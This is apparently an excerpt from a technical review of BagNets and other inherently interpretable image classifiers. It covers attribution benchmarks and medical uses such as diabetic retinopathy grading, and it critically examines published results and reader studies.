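The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues applies single deletion to ImageNet. It divides each image into 16 squares, fills one square at a time with zeros and records how far the logit of the correct class falls. It then compares these falls with the heatmap's total in each square. The in-domain single-deletion score is

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\Big( \big\langle A_p(x_t) \big\rangle_p,\; \big\langle S(x_t) - S(x_{t \setminus p}) \big\rangle_p \Big),$$

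where $A_p$ is the heatmap's total in square $p$, $S$ is the logit, $x_{t \setminus p}$ is image $t$ without square $p$, and $r$ is the Spearman correlation over the 16 squares. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a random ranking. Doubling all of a network's logits would not change the ranking, so the score allows comparisons between networks.

Before testing a network, the team trained it for another 30 rounds on ImageNet, with one random square missing from half of the images. This barely changed ResNet-50, whose probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But it changed which method won. Grad-CAM beat the best version of integrated gradients by 0.342 to 0.261 without the extra training and lost by 0.236 to 0.255 with it. The fill value mattered little, since rankings of the methods with random and blurred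 fills correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96.

The benchmark covers 23 attribution methods, 19 of them on ResNet-50. The accuracies below are top-1, measured after the extra training. For the last column, the team deleted the square in each image whose removal did the most damage.

| Network | Heatmap | IDSDS | Accuracy | Accuracy without the worst square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Its own | 0.797 | 68.4% | 55.2% |
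| B-cos ResNet-50 | Its own | 0.314 | 75.8% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, best version | 0.255 | 76.9% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.9% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.131 | 76.9% | 54.0% |

BagNet's lead is far larger here than on FunnyBirds. Removing the worst square also reduced its accuracy less than ResNet-50's and left it slightly ahead, probably because its evidence is spread over many patches. The extra training raised BagNet-33's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while no ResNet gained more than 0.8. The released BagNet therefore seems to have had room for improvement, especially since Xiang and colleagues later reached 73.0%.

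Much of BagNet's score follows from its architecture. Imagine a BagNet whose patches are exactly the 16 squares, with no overlap. Deleting square $p$ lowers the logit by

$$S(x) - S(x_{\setminus p}) = \frac{\ell(x_p) - \ell(0)}{16},$$

where $\ell(0)$ is the patch logit of a blank square. Since $\ell(0)$ is the same everywhere, the falls have the same order as the patch logits, and the score is 1. This would be true even of an untrained network with random weights. A high score is therefore no sign that the network has learned sensible features.

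BagNet-33 scores below 1 because its patches cross the borders between squares. Deleting one of the four central squares changes 121 of the model's 576 patches, only 9 of which lie entirely inside the square.

### Exact sums without locality

B-cos networks make a useful comparison because their heatmaps also add up to the class score. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$, so its output depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and give the angle more influence:

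$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top} x \; \big|\cos(x, \hat{w})\big|^{B-1}.$$

With $B = 2$, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 produces an output 0.81 times its length, compared with 0.09 times for a cosine of 0.3. The output is large only when the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify a class.

For a given image, each layer acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives one matrix for the whole network, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. If the network has no bias terms, multiplying each pixel value by its weight in the row for one class gives a heatmap that adds up to that class's logit. Researchers can convert many standard architectures to B-cos models, the strongest of which exceed 80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

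However, $W(x)$ depends on the whole image. Deleting a square changes the weights on all the others, so a pixel's contribution does not predict the effect of removing that pixel. A BagNet's patch logits do not change in this way. The gap between 0.314 and 0.797 suggests that locality matters more for this benchmark than an exact sum does, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Accuracy and attribution quality

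Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate a network was, the lower its best score tended to be. Most methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, and better on VGG-16. Scores also fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, while accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.8%. Removing batch normalisation and then the bias terms from ResNet-50 raised the scores of nearly all methods, but reduced accuracy to 75.1% and then 73.3%.

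The loss in accuracy varies with the design. The B-cos network scored higher than any method on ResNet-50 and was only about one percentage point less accurate. BagNet-33 lost 8.5 points of accuracy for a score about three times as high. The pattern may also partly reflect how strongly distant regions interact. Brendel and Bethge found more interaction in deeper networks, and a test that deletes one square at a time cannot capture it. If so, a low score for a deep network would not necessarily mean that its heatmaps are badly made.

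### Results since 2024

Other designs now come close to BagNet on FunnyBirds. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) report in *SIC* that SIC, a network that compares an image with stored training examples and uses B-cos layers, scored 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity. The average of these scores is 0.88, just below BagNet's. Wolf and colleagues consider BagNet's explanations faithful but criticise their lack of pixel-level detail.

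*DECAF* (You, 2026) needs only a network's output scores, so the auditor could use it. The method gradually reveals two versions of an image, with and without some feature, and tracks the difference between their scores. It separates responses that agree with the final difference from those that oppose it and those that vanish by the end. DECAF beat the general-purpose methods it was tested against on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. KernelSHAP, another query-based method, also did well on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to KernelSHAP querying the network on the same kind of deletions that the benchmark uses.

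*ConEx* (2026) still uses the FunnyBirds tests, but nobody appears to have published a new BagNet score on either benchmark.

### BagNets as an answer key

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge proposed using BagNets to test other explanation methods. Since a BagNet's patch contributions are known exactly, researchers could apply another method to a BagNet and check the result against the built-in heatmap. Unlike FunnyBirds, this test would work with real photographs and without deleting anything.

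The check would have limits. The known answer applies to patches, not pixels, and even a correct occlusion heatmap would differ from it somewhat (Section 4). More importantly, distant regions never interact in a BagNet, so a method could pass the test and still fail on a full network that recognises a car only when both wheels are visible. Failing on a BagNet would therefore be more informative than passing.

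The proposal does not seem to have caught on. Both benchmarks by Hesse and colleagues include BagNets among the methods being tested rather than as the standard for judging other methods. Researchers who want known answers have mostly built them into the data or the model. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models in which the relative importance of features was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing data sets for the same purpose. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers a customisable medical data set for testing correctness and contrastivity.

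*AttributionLab* (2023) shows why it is useful to test heatmaps against a known answer. In one of its designed settings, integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods in a deletion test but seventh when compared with the known answer. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47.

### Scoring a proxy's heatmap

Both benchmarks compare a heatmap with the network that produced it, so BagNet's high scores are no evidence that its heatmap describes a ResNet-50. But a small change would turn either benchmark into a test of transfer. For each image, one would calculate

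$$r\Big( \big\langle A_p^{\text{BagNet}}(x) \big\rangle_p,\; \big\langle S^{\text{full}}(x) - S^{\text{full}}(x_{\setminus p}) \big\rangle_p \Big),$$

which takes the heatmap from the BagNet and the falls in the logit from the full network. On FunnyBirds, this would avoid the unnatural images of the 2019 masking test.

No one appears to have run this test on a BagNet proxy. On ImageNet, the proxy would need an average correlation of only just over 0.255 to beat all 19 methods that Hesse and colleagues tried on ResNet-50, most of which use the network's internal values. But occlusion with the same 16 squares would score 1 by definition and needs only 17 queries per image, so a BagNet would be useful mainly where the auditor wants finer detail or has too many images to query.

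## When can a BagNet replace the full network instead of standing in for it?

If a BagNet is accurate enough to replace the full network, its heatmap explains the classifier that makes the decisions, so nobody has to check whether findings about the BagNet also hold for another network. Rudin recommends this kind of replacement. The auditor in the earlier example can't replace the classifier, but whoever builds or buys it can. Researchers have tried this mainly in medical imaging, especially with retinal images.

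### Evidence that fits into a patch

Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina. In a fundus photograph, which shows the back of the eye, it appears as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), small haemorrhages, and exudates (deposits of leaked material). Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). In the early grades the signs are small and scattered, so a classifier mostly needs to detect them and weigh how many there are. A BagNet does this well because it adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Its sum ignores how the parts are arranged, so it can mistake unconnected wheels for a bicycle, but several scattered haemorrhages are stronger evidence of disease than one.

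Full networks can predict from a fundus photograph whether a person is male or female, although ophthalmologists usually consider this hardly possible. In an early study, *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues found that a BagNet did about as well as Inception-v3, a more sophisticated convolutional network. Local features are therefore enough for the task. Inception-v3 may not rely on them, but that doesn't matter to someone who uses the BagNet instead.

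Averaging is a problem when the evidence is this small. A fundus photograph of 512 by 512 pixels gives BagNet-33 a grid of 60 by 60 patches, or 3,600, and a tiny lesion appears in about 16 to 25 of them. To raise the image's logit by 1, the lesion has to raise the logit of each of those patches by 144 to 225. A faint tint that adds 1 to every patch's logit has the same effect. Unless training discourages it, a BagNet can easily base much of its answer on weak evidence from healthy tissue.

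### A penalty on the heatmap

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found exactly this kind of clutter in an ordinary BagNet's maps for diabetic retinopathy. They built the layer swap from Section 2 into the network, as a 1 by 1 convolution that outputs the patch logits before averaging, and added a penalty on those logits to the training loss:

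$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(y, p) + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \big|\ell_c(x_i)\big|.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, known as an L1 or lasso penalty. For any class,

$$\sum_i \big|\ell_c(x_i)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_i \ell_c(x_i)\Big| = N\,|S_c|,$$

and the two sides are equal only if no patch logits of opposite sign cancel. For a given image logit, the penalty is therefore lowest for a map without cancellation, and it is the same whether one patch supplies all the evidence or many patches share it. Applied to the two images from Section 3 whose patch scores both average 1, the penalty would be proportional to 4 for the scores 1, 1, 1 and 1, and to 42 for 21, −19, 1 and 1. Patches whose logits do not help the classification tend towards zero, because any other value costs something.

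The penalty also limits the arbitrary shifts described in Section 3. Adding 7 to both of the sky's logits would raise its penalty from 2 to 16. Some shifts are still possible, since logits of 0 and 2 have the same penalty as −1 and 1.

Djoumessi and colleagues trained and tested their networks on 45,923 photographs from a public competition. They report the following results for referable disease (grades 2 to 4). Sensitivity is the share of eyes with referable disease that the network detects, and specificity is the share of eyes without it that the network correctly classifies as negative. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with referable disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it.

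| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.810 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.779 |
| Sparse BagNet-33 | 0.928 | 0.937 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

The table's accuracies are inconsistent with its sensitivities and specificities. Only about 12% of the photographs have grades 2 to 4, and with that share, the sensitivities and specificities imply accuracies of about 0.97. They match the published accuracies if roughly 27% of the images count as diseased, which is the share with any retinopathy. The comparison between the networks probably still holds, but it is unclear which task it describes. Either way, the sparse BagNet's lower performance is mostly due to lower sensitivity, as it missed 25% of diseased eyes and ResNet-50 missed 19%.

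In return, the maps became much easier to check. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images. Of the patches with positive scores, 21.9% contained a marked lesion for the ordinary BagNet and 79.1% for the sparse one. When she looked again at the sparse model's apparent false alarms, she judged that almost all of them probably showed lesions she had missed the first time. But she knew the model had flagged these patches, which could have influenced her.

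The penalty did more harm when the networks had to predict all five grades. Accuracy hardly changed, at 0.850 for the sparse BagNet, 0.864 for the ordinary one and 0.862 for ResNet-50. But the sparse BagNet never recognised grade 3, classifying 95% of those eyes as grade 2, and it recognised only 22% of grade 4 eyes. These two grades make up about 4% of the data, so even missing them all barely affects overall accuracy.

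Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture cannot detect the larger lesions of advanced disease. Patch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary BagNet uses patches of the same size and recognised 52% of grade 3 and 43% of grade 4. The penalty is a more likely cause, perhaps together with the shortage of examples. Mistaking grade 3 for grade 2 does not affect a yes-or-no referral decision, since both grades need a referral, but it would matter a great deal in deciding who needs treatment first.

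### Prototypes

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image but doesn't summarize which features the network uses across all images. Brendel and Bethge dropped the fixed vocabulary of visual words. *This actually looks like that* brings back a small vocabulary with Proto-BagNet, which classifies cross-sectional retinal scans by whether they show drusen, fatty deposits under the retina.

Proto-BagNet stores five prototypes for each class, each taken from a patch of a training image. It computes the squared distance $d$ between the features of every patch and every prototype, and converts it to a similarity,

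$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The similarity is large when the distance is close to zero. For each prototype, the network averages the five highest similarities in the image, and each class score depends only on that class's own prototypes. An eye specialist who saw the five disease prototypes without any context could describe each of them, for example as "soft drusen".

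To test whether the network uses only the regions it displays, the team masked everything in the test images except the five best matches for each prototype. This left at most 50 patches, covering no more than 22% of each image. The paper reports an AUC of 0.9918 with masking and 0.9916 without it. The difference is too small to mean anything, since it corresponds to about 12 of the 62,000 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan.

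This result follows largely from the design. The features of an unmasked patch depend only on the patch itself, so masking the rest of the image doesn't change its similarities to the prototypes. The score can change only if a masked area, or a patch on its edge, matches a prototype better. In an ordinary prototype network with a ResNet-50, masking can also change the features of unmasked patches, because those features depend on most of the image.

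Proto-BagNet is less simple than a BagNet. A patch counts only if fewer than five others match the prototype better, so the effects of changes far apart in the image no longer add up exactly. If an eye has ten nearly identical drusen, removing one may barely change the output.

Proto-BagNet was also less accurate than the other networks, although the team describes its performance as comparable. Its accuracy on 498 test scans was 0.968 (16 errors), compared with 0.988 (six errors) for the ordinary BagNet and 0.994 (three errors) for ResNet-50. Most of the loss therefore came from the prototypes and penalties rather than the small patches. Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 diseased eyes, compared with two for ResNet-50.

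### Do the maps help doctors?

A replacement has to be useful as well as transparent. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the sparse BagNet with six ophthalmologists who had 4 to 17 years of experience. The ophthalmologists had to decide whether a fundus photograph showed any retinopathy, including the mild form that even specialists find hard to see.

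The doctors graded 60 photographs in each of three conditions. In the first they had no help, in the second they saw the network's answer and its confidence, and in the third they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence. Each set contained 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The team chose the images so that the network was wrong on a quarter of them. The moderate-disease row below is calculated from the other published accuracies.

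| | No AI | Answer only | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's answer. With the boxes added, doctors made ten more correct decisions out of 360, a difference that chance could explain. For mild disease, they made 14 more out of 120, but that difference was not statistically significant either ($p = 0.13$). A doctor who copied the network would have been right 75% of the time, almost as often as the doctors who saw its answers.

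The boxes had a clearer effect on speed, cutting the time per image by 23% compared with no AI and by 26% compared with the answer alone. Doctors may save time by checking only the boxes, and so miss what the network missed. Djoumessi and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on the images that the network got wrong, but each set had only 15 of these, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Several features of the study make its results less certain. Three of the six doctors were authors of the paper, and the same three had marked the lesions used to evaluate the network's maps. The statistical analysis treats all 360 decisions in a condition as independent, although they come from six people looking at the same 60 images, so the published intervals are too narrow. The methods section does not mention randomizing the order of the three conditions. If the boxes always came last, practice may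 have contributed to the faster times, though the doctors were no faster in the second condition than in the first.

The study also didn't test doctors with boxes from a ResNet-50 and a conventional heatmap method, so it can't show that an exact heatmap helps more than an approximate one. The lesion comparison suggests it might. On the competition data, 94.1% of the BagNet's highlighted regions contained a marked lesion (the paper also gives 96.0%), compared with 65.6% for guided backpropagation, a gradient method, on ResNet-50. The BagNet's share was lower for mild disease, where doctors most need the boxes, than for moderate disease (78.3% versus 97.0%).

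Agreement with doctors is easier to interpret for a BagNet than for a ResNet-50. If a BagNet's heatmap highlights healthy tissue, the BagNet used that tissue as evidence. When guided backpropagation highlights healthy tissue, either the ResNet-50 relies on the wrong region or the method has misrepresented the network.

### Choosing the patch size

The right patch size depends on the task. *Machine Learning for Nuclear Mechano-Morphometric Biomarkers in Cancer Diagnosis* describes using PatchNet, an earlier network that also averages its classifications of patches, to identify cells from images of their nuclei. Patches of 11 by 11 pixels were enough to distinguish two types of cell by areas of high contrast. A pair that was harder to distinguish required patches of 17 by 17 pixels, which made the heatmap coarser.

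BagNets with larger patches are not always more accurate. Galiger and Bodó (2023), in *Explainable patch-level histopathology tissue type detection*, used BagNets to detect types of tissue in microscope images of tumours. BagNet-17 reached a validation accuracy of 94%, BagNet-9 93% and BagNet-33 88%. The validation set had just 100 images, so BagNet-17 classified only one more image correctly than BagNet-9.

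Galiger and Bodó trained a separate BagNet for each type of tissue, with one logit for "present" instead of two. A sigmoid function converts this logit $S$ to the probability $1/(1+e^{-S})$. Without a second map that can shift along with the first, the ambiguity from Section 3 disappears, and a positive patch logit always counts as evidence that the tissue is present. The validation and test images come with outlines of each tissue, so the heatmaps can be checked against them. Galiger and Bodó report that their BagNets outperformed less interpretable networks, and that adding rotated, flipped and skewed copies of the training images improved the accuracy and the heatmaps.

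A BagNet can be accurate with small patches and still produce a map that is hard to read. In *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?*, Pawlowski and Glocker (2019) adapted BagNets to three-dimensional brain scans of 652 healthy adults and tested them on 131. The model with the largest receptive field in the table has an ordinary ResNet-50 design.

| Receptive field | Average error in age | Accuracy for sex |
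|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 5.53 years | 83.2% |
| 17 mm | 5.32 years | 84.0% |
| 33 mm | 4.98 years | 84.0% |
| 177 mm | 3.86 years | 80.9% |

Pawlowski and Glocker call these results comparable. That is fair for sex, where the best network classified about four more people correctly than the worst. For age, the error was 43% higher with the smallest patches than with the largest, so wider context evidently helped.

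They found the maps hard to interpret, especially for age, where a few extreme values dominated the average. A BagNet trained to predict age only has to get the average over patches right. Two patches with values of 150 and −50 give an age of 50, though neither value makes sense as the age of a piece of brain. The sparse BagNet's penalty might help if the average age were subtracted first, so that zero meant "no evidence either way".

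These maps are also less local than the patch sizes suggest. Pawlowski and Glocker used instance normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over the whole scan, so distant regions can affect every patch score (see Section 3). Some of the small-patch networks' accuracy may therefore come from information about the whole scan.

### Adding attention for larger lesions

Age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, can produce larger lesions than early diabetic retinopathy. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model* tests the same networks on both diseases. The hybrid inserts an attention module between BagNet-33's features and the layer that computes the class scores. Kappa in the table measures agreement with the true grades beyond chance.

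| Network | Diabetic retinopathy, accuracy | Kappa | Macular degeneration, accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.899 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.882 |
| BagNet with attention | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.895 |
| Sparse BagNet with attention | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.905 |

For diabetic retinopathy, the plain BagNet matches ResNet-50, and adding attention barely improves it. For macular degeneration, the BagNet is 3.7 percentage points behind, and attention recovers most of that gap. The attention module increases the number of weights from 16 million to 63 million, so wider context may not be the only reason for the improvement.

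The hybrid's map still averages exactly to the class logits, because attention comes before the class scores and only averaging comes after. But each cell can now depend on a larger area of the photograph. Attention operates within windows of 10 by 10 cells, both on BagNet-33's 60 by 60 grid and on a copy at half the resolution, where the same window spans 20 by 20 of the original cells. Twenty patches, each 33 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels apart, cover $33 + 19 \times 8 = 185$ pixels, so a cell can depend on an area at least that wide, which is more than a third of the photograph's width. The module's convolutions extend this area further.

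The windows preserve a weaker kind of locality, since a lesion on the far side of the eye cannot affect the cell. But the same patch can still get different scores depending on what surrounds it within the window. A cell might be bright because there is a lesion at that spot, or because a lesion 100 pixels away raised the score of healthy tissue. In a test on 81 images of diabetic retinopathy, the sparse hybrid's bright regions contained lesions more often than the plain BagNet's did. That is encouraging for doctors, but the result covers only those images, whereas a BagNet's locality holds for every image.

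### Class maps in ordinary networks

The map's exact sum does not require small patches, so an ordinary network can also be built with such a map. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) does this for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 by replacing their final layers with a 1 by 1 convolution that produces a map for each class, followed by averaging. For ResNet-50, this is the layer swap again. Without a penalty, the modified ResNet-50 can compute exactly the same functions as the original, and its map is a class activation map.

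The accuracies are correspondingly close. On fundus photographs, ResNet-50 scored 0.899 both with and without the change. On chest X-rays, it scored 0.942 with the change and 0.953 without it. VGG-16, whose original final layers are more complicated, scored slightly higher with the change on both datasets.

The main novelty is the choice of penalties during training. A lasso penalty produces sparse maps, as in the sparse BagNet. A ridge penalty suits findings that cover a large area. Djoumessi and Berens describe it as smoothing the map without forcing values to zero. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, lasso maps had the largest share of their evidence inside the boxes doctors drew, while ridge maps covered those boxes most completely.

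Someone who deploys such a network knows exactly how the cells of its last grid add up to the answer. But each cell still depends on most of the image, so the map has the same weakness as the class activation maps in Section 1. Djoumessi and Berens list the coarse 16 by 16 grid as a limitation and attribute it partly to the large receptive fields. A finer grid alone would not stop each cell from depending on most of the image.

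Giving up locality can improve accuracy. The sparse ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.923 for detecting any diabetic retinopathy, compared with 0.904 for the sparse BagNet in the 2025 reader study. Both networks used the same competition data but come from separate experiments, so training differences may account for part of the gap.

### When the replacement is worth making

A buyer should compare the BagNet with the full network class by class and on data from elsewhere, since an average can hide a failure like the one on grade 3. The reader study's BagNet was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five of ten outside data sets, by up to 8.9 percentage points, and less accurate on the other five, by up to 10.4. On the largest outside set, with 12,513 images from China, the BagNet detected 66.9% of diseased eyes and ResNet-50 detected 80.0%. Djoumessi and colleagues call the two networks comparable, but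 a screening programme would probably not accept that difference in detection without at least lowering the BagNet's threshold for reporting disease.

If the BagNet falls short because the lesions are too large for its patches, shrinking the image may help. A 33-pixel patch covers about 6% of the width of a 512-pixel photograph, but about 13% if the photograph is shrunk to 256 pixels. However, this would also shrink a microaneurysm from 4 pixels wide to 2. No single patch size suits a disease whose important signs range from tiny dots to damage across much of the retina.

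Combining a BagNet with a full network can improve accuracy, but then the BagNet's map no longer explains the whole decision. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* combines the features of a BagNet-33 and a ResNet-50 to detect a muscle disease in MRI scans. The combination classified better than either network alone, but an evaluation with seven radiologists found that its heatmaps lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

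The carmaker in the first section might also consider replacing its full network with a BagNet. In the driving experiment, the BagNet was almost as accurate as ResNet-50 overall. But on images containing patches that the BagNet wrongly counted as evidence of a car, it gave false alarms more than three times as often as ResNet-50. This comparison is unfair to the BagNet because the researchers chose those patches for their effect on it. Still, a network that classifies each patch without context can't use the rest of the image to tell that a car-like patch belongs to a trash can. The BagNet's heatmap would show the carmaker exactly which patch caused a false alarm, but would not prevent it.
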